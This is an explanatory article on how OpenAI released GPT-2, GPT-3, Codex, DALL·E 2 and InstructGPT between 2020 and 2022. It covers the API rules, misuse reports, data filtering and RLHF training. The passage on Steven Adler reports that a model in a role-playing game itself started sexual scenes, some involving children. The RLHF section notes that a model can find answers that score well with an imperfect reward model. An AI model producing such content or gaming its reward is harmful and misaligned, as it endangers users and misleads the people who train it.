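# OpenAI's blog from 2020 to 2022: GPT-3, the API and the road to ChatGPT

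## How did OpenAI come to sell access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it?

Between June 2020 and November 2022, the artificial intelligence company OpenAI announced on its blog systems that write text, write computer code and make images, beginning with a commercial version of GPT-3 and ending with ChatGPT. In many of the posts, OpenAI also explained how it planned to release the system safely. OpenAI had let anyone download its earlier models of this kind, but it sold access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the model itself.

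GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, so it can continue any text it receives. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. Training adjusts the network's weights, billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's consent. They can also alter it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. With an API (application programming interface), the weights stay on the developer's computers, and customers send prompts over the internet and get text back.

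### A non-profit that needed money

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the founding statement, in which Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues promised research free of any need for financial return, and AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The word "safely" meant they were not promising to publish everything whatever the risk. In its 2016 tax filing, OpenAI said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. The programmer Simon Willison compared the filings year by year and found that OpenAI dropped that passage in 2018.

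In the same year, OpenAI adopted a Charter that stated its mission as making sure everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. It also expected to need substantial resources, and to publish less because of safety and security concerns. So two years before GPT-3, OpenAI had already stated both of the motives that people later argued over.

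In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the non-profit, whose board controlled the company. OpenAI wrote that it was working only on new technology at the time, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return after it had built safe AGI. Fortune (2019) described two pressures behind the change: many rival corporate labs belonged to companies with cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for server time, and Elon Musk, OpenAI's biggest initial donor, had reduced his commitment in early 2018.

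Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said in its announcement of the deal that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but rejected the idea because it "would mean changing our focus". It planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI nevertheless launched a product, its API, in June 2020.

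### GPT-2 in stages

Meanwhile, OpenAI had been experimenting with how to publish, beginning with *Better language models and their implications*, the February 2019 post that introduced GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and had learned from 8 million web pages. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing, and it cited the Charter's passage on publishing less. OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it thought withholding the full model would give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

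In May OpenAI named the method "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models gradually so that people could study each one and its effects before the next appeared. A version with 124 million parameters came out in February, followed by one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI and outside partners looked for signs of danger. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. By then OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one independent researcher announced on Twitter that he had replicated GPT-2 and intended to release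 his copy, but later decided against it.

The November findings were mixed. Readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI took the small rise from the previous version's 6.72 as a reason to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. It was impossible to tell from these findings whether the delay had prevented any harm, because there was no immediate release to compare it with. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) has since called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced.

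### What GPT-3 could do

OpenAI's researchers described GPT-3 in a paper of May 2020. At 175 billion parameters it was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, with much the same design. The main finding was that a model of this size could pick up a task from the prompt alone. Until then a developer who wanted a language model to translate, say, would usually fine-tune it on thousands of examples. With GPT-3 the developer could write a few examples into the prompt, in a form like this:

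> Translate English to French:
> bread => pain
> apple => pomme
> window => fenêtre
> cheese =>

The most likely continuation of this text is "fromage". The examples make it more probable than the others without changing the model's weights. The researchers called this few-shot learning and compared it with prompts that contained one example or none. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. But it did no better than chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

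Few-shot learning also made GPT-3 much easier to sell. If a customer can set up a new task by typing a few lines, one model on OpenAI's servers can serve thousands of different businesses, and none needs the weights.

The GPT-3 paper's section on broader impacts covers misuse, bias and energy use. The researchers expected language models to make it easier to do anything harmful that depends on writing text, from disinformation to phishing. Since GPT-2's release they had been watching forums where people discuss such schemes, and had found people talking about using language models but no one doing so successfully. They also tested GPT-3 for gender bias with 388 occupations, and for 83% of them it was more likely to follow the job title with a word for a man than with one for a woman.

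The result most relevant to release came from a test with news articles. The researchers took 25 headlines and subheadings from the news site Newser and had models of several sizes write an article of roughly 200 words for each. About 80 people in the United States judged each model, reading a mix of real and generated articles and choosing among five answers, from very likely human to very likely machine. They were right 86% of the time with a deliberately bad control model and 52% of the time with GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy with GPT-3 was also 52% in a second round, which used world news articles of about 500 words.

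This test measured whether readers could tell that a machine had written an article. It did not measure whether the articles would mislead anyone or whether propagandists would find them useful. Still, OpenAI had written in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely as generated text grew more reliable and coherent, and people could barely tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones. OpenAI therefore had better grounds for caution than it had with GPT-2, though it still had not seen the harm it feared.

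### The API and its rules

On 11 June 2020, two weeks after the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI (2020) opened its API to a limited group of testers. Customers could try it on almost any task in English and fine-tune a model on their own examples. Early users included Reddit, the study-tool company Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by pointing out that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology.

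In a Q&A below the announcement, OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over open weights. First, income from customers would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller ones could afford an API. Third, OpenAI could not predict what people would do with the models, so it thought it "inherently safer" to start with an API and broaden access over time than to publish weights it could not take back.

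Developers had to pass a review before their applications could go live. OpenAI asked whether the application was a kind of use it supported, how open-ended and risky it was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users would be. OpenAI would cut off any use that caused, or was meant to cause, physical, emotional or psychological harm, such as harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Developers could also lose access for having too few safeguards against misuse by their own users.

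OpenAI put particular weight on how open-ended an application was, meaning how far it let people generate large amounts of text on any subject, from any prompt, with nothing to slow them down. Presumably this was because a reviewer can judge a complaint-sorting program by its purpose, but the purpose of a program that will write anything depends on who is using it. Developers could lower the risk by having a person check the output, restricting who could use the application, filtering content, capping the length of text, monitoring use or limiting the topics.

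The stored version of the post has an update note dated 18 September 2020, so some of its wording may be later than the launch. All three reasons date from the launch, since they appear in VentureBeat's launch report. At least one sentence became blunter after June, when OpenAI wrote that its models' biases would appear "on occasion" in generated text. The stored version omits "on occasion". The detailed review questions may date from either the launch or the update.

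### Money or control?

An API brings in money and lets the developer cut off users. A company that cared only about revenue or only about preventing misuse would have chosen it, so the choice alone doesn't show which motive mattered more to OpenAI, though the separate arguments can still be tested.

The argument from cost is the weakest. It explains why OpenAI would offer an API, but not why it would withhold the weights, since it could have done one without the other. The argument also weakens the concern about misuse. VentureBeat cited estimates that GPT-3 needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory and had cost over $12 million to train. If only large organisations could run such a model, few spammers could. But that barrier would have been temporary, because computing gets cheaper and weights can't be withdrawn once they are published.

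The misuse argument rests on that last point, and it does not depend on anyone having caused harm yet. There is some evidence that OpenAI meant it, because the company had acted on the same fear in February 2019, when it had no product to protect, although VentureBeat recalled that some critics had called the GPT-2 decision a publicity stunt. But OpenAI's position on products changed quickly. In March 2019 it was building none, in July it thought one would be a distraction, and by June 2020 it was taking applications for access to one. The need for money explains that sequence better than any discovery about safety.

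OpenAI openly listed revenue first among its reasons for selling access. Speaking to Vanian (2020) for *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, chief executive Sam Altman defended the commercial turn with a line from Walt Disney about making money to make more movies. He did not think OpenAI could succeed in its mission without such steps.

Cases where safety and income conflict would be better evidence of OpenAI's motives. Turning away open-ended applications is one such case, because it loses sales. Yet Vanian named Latitude among the first testers. Latitude makes AI Dungeon, a game in which players type whatever they like and the model continues the story, which is close to the kind of application OpenAI considered most open to misuse. A small trial may be the right place to try a risky use, so the example is weak evidence about motives, but it does show that OpenAI was willing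 to make exceptions.

### The licence to Microsoft

The other case came on 22 September 2020, when Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for use in its own products, and described the deal as a way to democratise AI. OpenAI (2020) did not use the word "exclusive" in its own post that day, and stressed that the deal did not affect access through the API, for which it had received tens of thousands of applications. The technology news site GeekWire explained that other companies could still send prompts to GPT-3, but only Microsoft would have its code and underlying advances.

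Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". Musk, who was no longer at OpenAI, tweeted that Microsoft had essentially captured the company, according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI’s GPT-3*. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, disagreed. He thought OpenAI was still working to benefit humanity and had to become more commercial to compete with the corporate labs.

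OpenAI spokesperson Kelly Sims said that nothing would change for current or future users, according to Vice's *OpenAI Exclusively Licensed Its Language-Generating Software to Microsoft*. The reply addressed the fear that customers would lose the API, but it did not address the complaint that a laboratory founded for everyone's benefit had given one of the world's richest companies something that nobody else could have.

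Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology made that complaint most fully, in The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3*. Riedl takes democratising AI to mean that everyone can build AI systems, which requires access to the models themselves. He accepted that GPT-3 was too big for most people to run. But earlier models came with no terms of service, and OpenAI could switch the API off for anyone, which made it a gatekeeper. He asked by what principles it would decide whom to cut off, whether it could monitor use at such a scale, what recourse injured people would have, and whether it might study its customers' prompts and copy their best ideas. The review questions and the list of banned uses partly answer the first question. However, OpenAI mentioned no appeal and no outside body that would check its decisions. In 2020 OpenAI alone held the power to cut off users, and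 it could use that power against a competitor or an activist as well as a spammer.

Income explains the Microsoft licence better than it explains any of OpenAI's other decisions about GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI had declined to publish the model partly because it could not withdraw published weights, and three months later it agreed to give Microsoft direct access. The two decisions were consistent, because a contract with one large, identifiable firm is far safer than open weights. But OpenAI's post set out no review of what Microsoft would build and no limits on how it could use the model.

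### The argument since 2020

OpenAI ended the API's waiting list in November 2021 but continued to withhold the weights of its most capable models. Its best evidence for withholding them came later, when OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI seeing them. The case shows that OpenAI could withdraw access and did so. It is harder to say how much harm this prevented, since a hacker who loses one model can look for another.

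In the same comment, OpenAI acknowledged that open weights have benefits an API lacks. Academics can study a model's internals, and users can run the model locally and adapt it. OpenAI concluded that both kinds of release had a place, provided that developers of highly capable models first tested what a malicious user could do by fine-tuning the weights.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It argued that they would serve people who needed to run or customise a model themselves, including those with small budgets. To test their safety, OpenAI had fine-tuned the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and found that even this version stayed below the level of danger that its own rules class as high.

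## How did OpenAI widen access to its text, code and image models, and what did it report learning?

After opening the GPT-3 API in June 2020, OpenAI launched several other systems the same way, letting in a small group, watching what they did, and then admitting more people. By September 2022 it was calling this "iterative deployment", meaning it released successive systems to real users and used what it learned to make the next release safer. Access grew quickly in 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI published few measurements that could show whether its safeguards worked.

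### Code and text

On 10 August 2021 OpenAI (2021) opened a private beta of Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that writes code. Its training data included billions of lines of public source code. Codex already powered GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that OpenAI and GitHub had launched a month earlier. Developers joined a waiting list through a form that asked what they wanted to build, according to ZDNet's *OpenAI says 'Hello, World!' with private beta for Codex code generation tool*.

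OpenAI pointed out that GPT-3 could affect the world only through the people who read its text. Codex produces working code, so people can use it to operate other software by typing commands in English. OpenAI presented this as a benefit, but it also creates a new risk, because a bad program can do damage without anyone reading its code and acting on it. For safety, OpenAI planned to continue its GPT-3 approach of reviewing applications and expanding them gradually.

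On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for the GPT-3 API, so any developer in a supported country could sign up and start experimenting. It credited the change to its progress with safeguards, listing models that followed instructions better, a service for more truthful question-answering, a free content filter for developers, reviews of applications before they went live, and monitoring for misuse. It gave no figures for any of these, so outsiders could not tell how much harmful text the filter caught or missed.

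OpenAI also named nine categories of content that users must not knowingly generate: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. It said it banned some of these, such as adult content, because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. It expected to relax some of these bans as its filters improved.

### What OpenAI reported about misuse

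Eight authors gave a much fuller account in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published that March. They described five practices:

- analysing risks before release, using safety tests and red teaming (having people attack a system to find its flaws);
- starting with a small group of users;
- running pilots of new kinds of use with a few customers;
- keeping track of use, by reviewing applications and limiting how much text customers could generate and how fast;
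- reviewing safety incidents and major releases in detail afterwards.

OpenAI's main finding was that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. The company had prepared for misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex. It later stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than political disinformation, including writing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

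This is useful evidence of what an AI company will run into, but weaker evidence of how common disinformation was. Medical spam is fairly easy to recognise, whereas a competent influence operation would produce comments that look like anyone else's, so OpenAI would have caught a smaller share of them. OpenAI itself asked what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect.

OpenAI's best example of learning from use was its limit on text length. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped how much text its models could generate at once. It then let a small number of customers generate longer text in a pilot, and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater risk, because they can spread misleading content or draw attention to it. It did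 not publish the number of customers or the rates of violation, so nobody else could check the result.

OpenAI also admitted some mistakes. It had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it had filtered the training data for toxic text less aggressively than it might have. It had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy. It also found that existing academic tests were often a poor guide to the problems it saw in practice. Some measured only one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions although customers were using the models to write. OpenAI had built its own tests and classifiers in response, but said its internal studies of social impact had "often raised more questions than answers".

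OpenAI also found that safety and sales often went together. Customers preferred the InstructGPT models, which it had trained to follow users' intentions, and limits meant to curb spam also helped customers control their spending. OpenAI did not expect this always to be true. For instance, fully automated copywriting might benefit the people who sell the copy but make online information worse.

OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents during 2022. In June it joined the developers Cohere and AI21 Labs in a statement of principles, *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), which urged providers to disclose what they learned about safety and misuse. The statement contained no incident figures. OpenAI published some that year for its image generator, but it is not clear whether it later published any for its text models.

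### A case the posts left out

Steven Adler, one of the eight authors, later described a case that OpenAI had not mentioned. In an October 2025 essay for The New York Times, available in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he recalled leading OpenAI's product safety team in the spring of 2021. The team found that a prominent customer's text-based role-playing game was quickly turning to sexual fantasies, some of which involved children or violent abduction. Both the players and the model initiated them. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models.

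Adler did not name the game, but his description fits AI Dungeon, whose maker Latitude was among the API's first testers. In April 2021 Latitude released an update to block content related to child sexual abuse. Many players were furious, and the game's Google Play rating fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*.

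Adler was writing four years later, as a critic of the company, but the dates match. His account partly supports OpenAI's approach, since the company discovered a serious problem in a live product and changed its rules. It also shows how much OpenAI left out of its public statements. When the company banned adult content in November 2021, it did not mention the episode, and in March 2022 it noted only that erotic content was correlated with misuse. Other developers would have wanted to know how large the problem was, and above all that the model sometimes started the scenes itself, which a company looking only for people misusing its model could miss.

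In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would allow erotic content for verified adults, saying it had mitigated the mental health risks. Adler replied that OpenAI should prove it and publish regular reports, with earlier figures for comparison. By March 2026, the industry was retreating from such material, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

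### CLIP and the first DALL·E

OpenAI announced its first two systems linking text and images on 5 January 2021, and it treated their social effects very differently. *CLIP* introduced a model that judges how well text fits an image. In training, CLIP had to pick which of 32,768 texts belonged with an image. Anyone can then turn it into a classifier by writing labels. To sort photos of pets, CLIP compares each one with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and chooses the better match.

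OpenAI tested CLIP on photos of people, using labels that included racial categories and a few offensive terms such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP gave the offensive labels to about 32.3% of the images of people aged 20 or under. When OpenAI added the label "child", the figure fell to about 8.7%. Only the labels had changed, and whoever uses CLIP chooses those. OpenAI also found that CLIP could pick the right celebrity from 100 candidates 59.2% of the time, which was worse than existing commercial systems. It released CLIP's code but raised this ability as a possible surveillance risk.

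The other system, DALL·E, was a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that made images from captions. It treated the caption and image as one sequence of up to 1,280 symbols and predicted them one after another, much as a language model predicts text. OpenAI acknowledged in *DALL·E* (2021) that such models could have broad effects on society, but put off studying their economic impact, their bias and the longer-term ethical questions. It showed examples of DALL·E's images without offering access to the model.

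### DALL·E 2, stage by stage

OpenAI prepared more carefully for DALL·E 2, which made more realistic images than the original DALL·E, at four times the resolution. In February 2022 it invited 23 outside researchers to red-team the system, according to a Vox article in the AI Incident Database. A main suggestion of theirs was to start with only trusted users, and OpenAI agreed. It then widened access four times in seven months.

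| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 | Use reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users | None |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waiting list | Over 3 million images in total |
| 20 July | 1 million people from the waiting list, invited over several weeks, with paid credits | None |
| 28 September | Anyone who signed up | Over 1.5 million users and 2 million images a day |
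| 3 November | Developers, through an API | Over 3 million users and 4 million images a day |

These dates come from the announcements of each stage, and the day in September comes from PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available to Everyone* (2022). The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) now dates every earlier stage a month too early, but an archived copy of the post has the right months.

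The main evidence about misuse comes from the May announcement, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022). OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations of its rules, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. The confirmed rate was therefore below 0.015%, which would mean about 450 violations at most even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images.

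The rate excludes images that users generated but did not download or share, as well as violations that OpenAI's detection system missed. Most of the users were trusted people whom OpenAI had chosen, so the rate could not show how the general public would behave.

OpenAI nevertheless expanded access quickly. At 1,000 people a week, admitting a million would have taken about 19 years, but two months later it began inviting a million within weeks. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) describes the safeguards OpenAI had improved during the preview. It now rejected uploaded photos with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, its content filters were more accurate, and it monitored use with both software and people. But it published no new violation rate in July, September or November. Comparing a new rate with May's would have shown whether the safeguards still worked with a much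 larger and less select group.

Safety was one reason OpenAI had limited the number of DALL·E 2 users. Michigan Public (2022) reported that company officials also worried their servers would "melt down" if too many people used it at once. The July stage also brought in revenue, since users could buy credits for about 460 images for $15.

### Filtering the training data

OpenAI described the safeguards it applied to DALL·E 2's training data in far more detail than the others. It removed violent and sexual images from a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures before training the model. Its researchers defined each category, gathered a few hundred examples and counterexamples, and trained classifiers to recognise it. People checked flagged pictures to reduce false alarms, and the researchers searched for images similar to known misses to find others the classifiers had missed.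 They preferred to remove too much, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed roughly 5% of the data, and most of those images broke no rule.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit content but was more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the filters had removed more pictures of women because the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and perhaps because the classifiers were biased too. Consistent with this explanation, filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

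OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight, and it explained the idea with cats and dogs. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of each, and a filter removes 50 of the cats and 75 of the dogs. A model trained on the remaining 50 cats and 25 dogs will probably draw cats about twice as often. If every dog picture counts double during training, the 25 dogs have the same influence as the 50 cats.

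Nobody can list every group that a filter might thin out, so OpenAI automated the step. It trained another classifier on equal samples from the original and filtered data to estimate which one an image came from. Each image's weight was then

> P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

where P(unfiltered | image) is the estimated probability that the image came from the original data. An image with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

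In the cats-and-dogs case, dogs make up 1/2 of the original data and 1/3 of the filtered data. The probability that a dog picture came from the original data is 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5, which gives a weight of 1.5. The same calculation for cats gives a probability of 3/7 and a weight of 0.75, so each dog picture again counts twice as much as each cat picture.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier fairly weak by building it on a small version of CLIP. It wanted the classifier to pick up broad groups that the filter had affected, and a stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead. After reweighting, one of the words "man" and "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the original data, and the other was 1% more frequent. It is unclear which was which, because OpenAI swapped the earlier figures for the two words when it reported this result.

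Reweighting could only undo the bias that the filters had added, and the original data still favoured men as chief executives. In July OpenAI therefore added a technique that made images more diverse when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. In October 2023, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reported that the next model's images of people still showed mostly white, young women by default.

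OpenAI had clearer success in preventing its image model from copying training images. Earlier internal models sometimes did this, and OpenAI found a few hundred cases when it tested 50,000 prompts. The copied images all had many near-duplicates in the training data, such as the same drawing of a clock showing different times. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, and trained a new model. When it repeated the search, it found no copies, and human judges slightly preferred the new model's images.

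These before-and-after comparisons are the strongest evidence OpenAI gave for any of DALL·E 2's safeguards, and they came from laboratory experiments that needed no outside users. Early users did contribute to the diversity technique by flagging biased images during the preview.

### Rivals without a waiting list

Competitors made their image generators publicly available while OpenAI was still admitting people in stages. Midjourney launched an open beta in mid-July 2022, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as open source in August, as VentureBeat noted when OpenAI ended its waiting list in September.

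Stable Diffusion's release in August challenged OpenAI's cautious approach, because people whom OpenAI turned away could now download an open model instead. OpenAI could still limit what people did with DALL·E 2, but its limits had much less effect on what they could do with AI images in general. Its caution had delayed wider access by at most a few months, which gave OpenAI time to improve its own filters.

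Competition may also explain OpenAI's timing. OpenAI began its large beta within days of Midjourney's opening and dropped the waiting list in September, the month after Stable Diffusion came out. It attributed dropping the list to better safety systems and did not mention competitors. Both explanations fit the dates, but without a violation rate from the summer, there is little evidence that safety was the deciding factor.

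Late in 2022, OpenAI gave developers more freedom than GPT-3's first customers had. It opened the DALL·E image API to all its API customers at once and told them that built-in filters would handle the difficult parts of moderation (*DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022). Microsoft was already adding DALL·E to its Bing search engine and to a design app.

### "Safety" and "ethics"

OpenAI's vocabulary changed over the same period. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles from OpenAI's website, grouping related forms such as "safe" and "safety".

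| Word group | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 27 | 24 | 64 |
| Risk | 9 | 12 | 45 |
| Alignment | 4 | 4 | 57 |
| Ethics | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Wilfley and colleagues argue that OpenAI treated ethics as part of safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). They say this favours technical staff over social scientists and the communities that AI affects, and they call the pattern ethics-washing, which means using moral language to gain reputation without making binding commitments.

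The counts are better evidence of the change in wording than of that charge. They are raw totals, so they also rise when OpenAI publishes more or longer posts. OpenAI also wrote in 2022 about racial and gender bias, job losses and the working conditions of people who review model outputs, which are ethical subjects whether or not the word appears. Some of the jump in "alignment" is probably due to InstructGPT, which OpenAI said it had built to make progress on long-term alignment problems, at first with no commercial aim.

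## How did InstructGPT work, and what was OpenAI's plan for aligning stronger systems?

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a new family of language models, the default on its API. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) traced many of GPT-3's faults to its training task. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text rather than to safely do what a user asks.

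OpenAI illustrated the gap with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with similar requests, such as "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a sensible prediction, because on a web page such a line might well be part of a list of exercises. InstructGPT explained that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth.

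OpenAI got this behaviour by using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and a second model learns from the rankings to score new answers. Researchers first developed the technique for simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI later used it for ChatGPT.

### Training in three steps

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, who began by writing good answers to prompts. Some prompts came from customers who had tried earlier models on the API's test page, and the labellers wrote the rest. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, using about 13,000 prompts, in a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

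In the second step, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity as small as possible:

> loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K, 2)) × E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

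Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l is the one the labeller liked less. r_θ is the score given by the reward model, whose weights are θ. K is the number of answers in the ranking and C(K, 2) is the number of pairs they form, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. E is an average over the data, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer.

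The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the other, and large when it ranks them the wrong way round. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, σ gives a probability of 0.88 and the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the pair adds about 2.13.

The third step is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The fine-tuned model writes an answer to one of about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then changes the model's weights a little to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person judges these answers, so the process can run through far more of them than labellers could read. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

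> objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(x′) ]

where φ stands for the weights of the model in training, π_RL(y | x) is the probability it gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the supervised model gives to the same answer.

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a model trained too hard to maximize that score may find answers that score well but read badly. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become 1,000 times more likely than it was under the supervised model loses about 0.14 points. The last term rewards the model for predicting x′, which is text from GPT-3's original training data rather than an answer to a prompt.

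### The alignment tax

OpenAI added that last term because its first RLHF models had become worse at some academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax". OpenAI worried that if aligning a model made it less capable, developers would have a reason to use unaligned models.

Mixing in the original data recovered most of the loss and worked better than raising the penalty β. The new model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, but still trailed it on translation and on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP. OpenAI therefore slightly overstated the result when it wrote in January that it had not had to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities. By August, some customers had told the company that InstructGPT was much less creative than the original models, a difference the benchmarks had not shown.

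Aligning GPT-3 added little to the cost of training it. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second).

### What improved and what did not

Labellers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. The test prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training. The customers had written these prompts for early InstructGPT models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompts written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

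In the January post, OpenAI also gave scores for safety, combining the three sizes of model it had trained.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Invented facts (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
| Suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 0.811 | 0.880 | 0.902 |

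The figures for invented facts come from tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the prompt. InstructGPT invented facts far less often than GPT-3 (the March paper puts InstructGPT's rate at 21%, slightly above the post's figure), but the supervised model did so less than half as often as InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning had therefore increased the rate of invented facts, although labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers overall to the supervised model's.

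OpenAI used an automatic metric to measure InstructGPT's improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. Two of the test's creators pointed out that this metric overstated the gain. When people judged the answers, the gains were "small but significant", and the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues dropped an earlier claim from the NeurIPS version of their paper that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

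Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on its instructions. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, and about as many without that instruction. It was more toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be as biased and offensive as possible. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. Rates of sexual and violent content were already low and did not change significantly.

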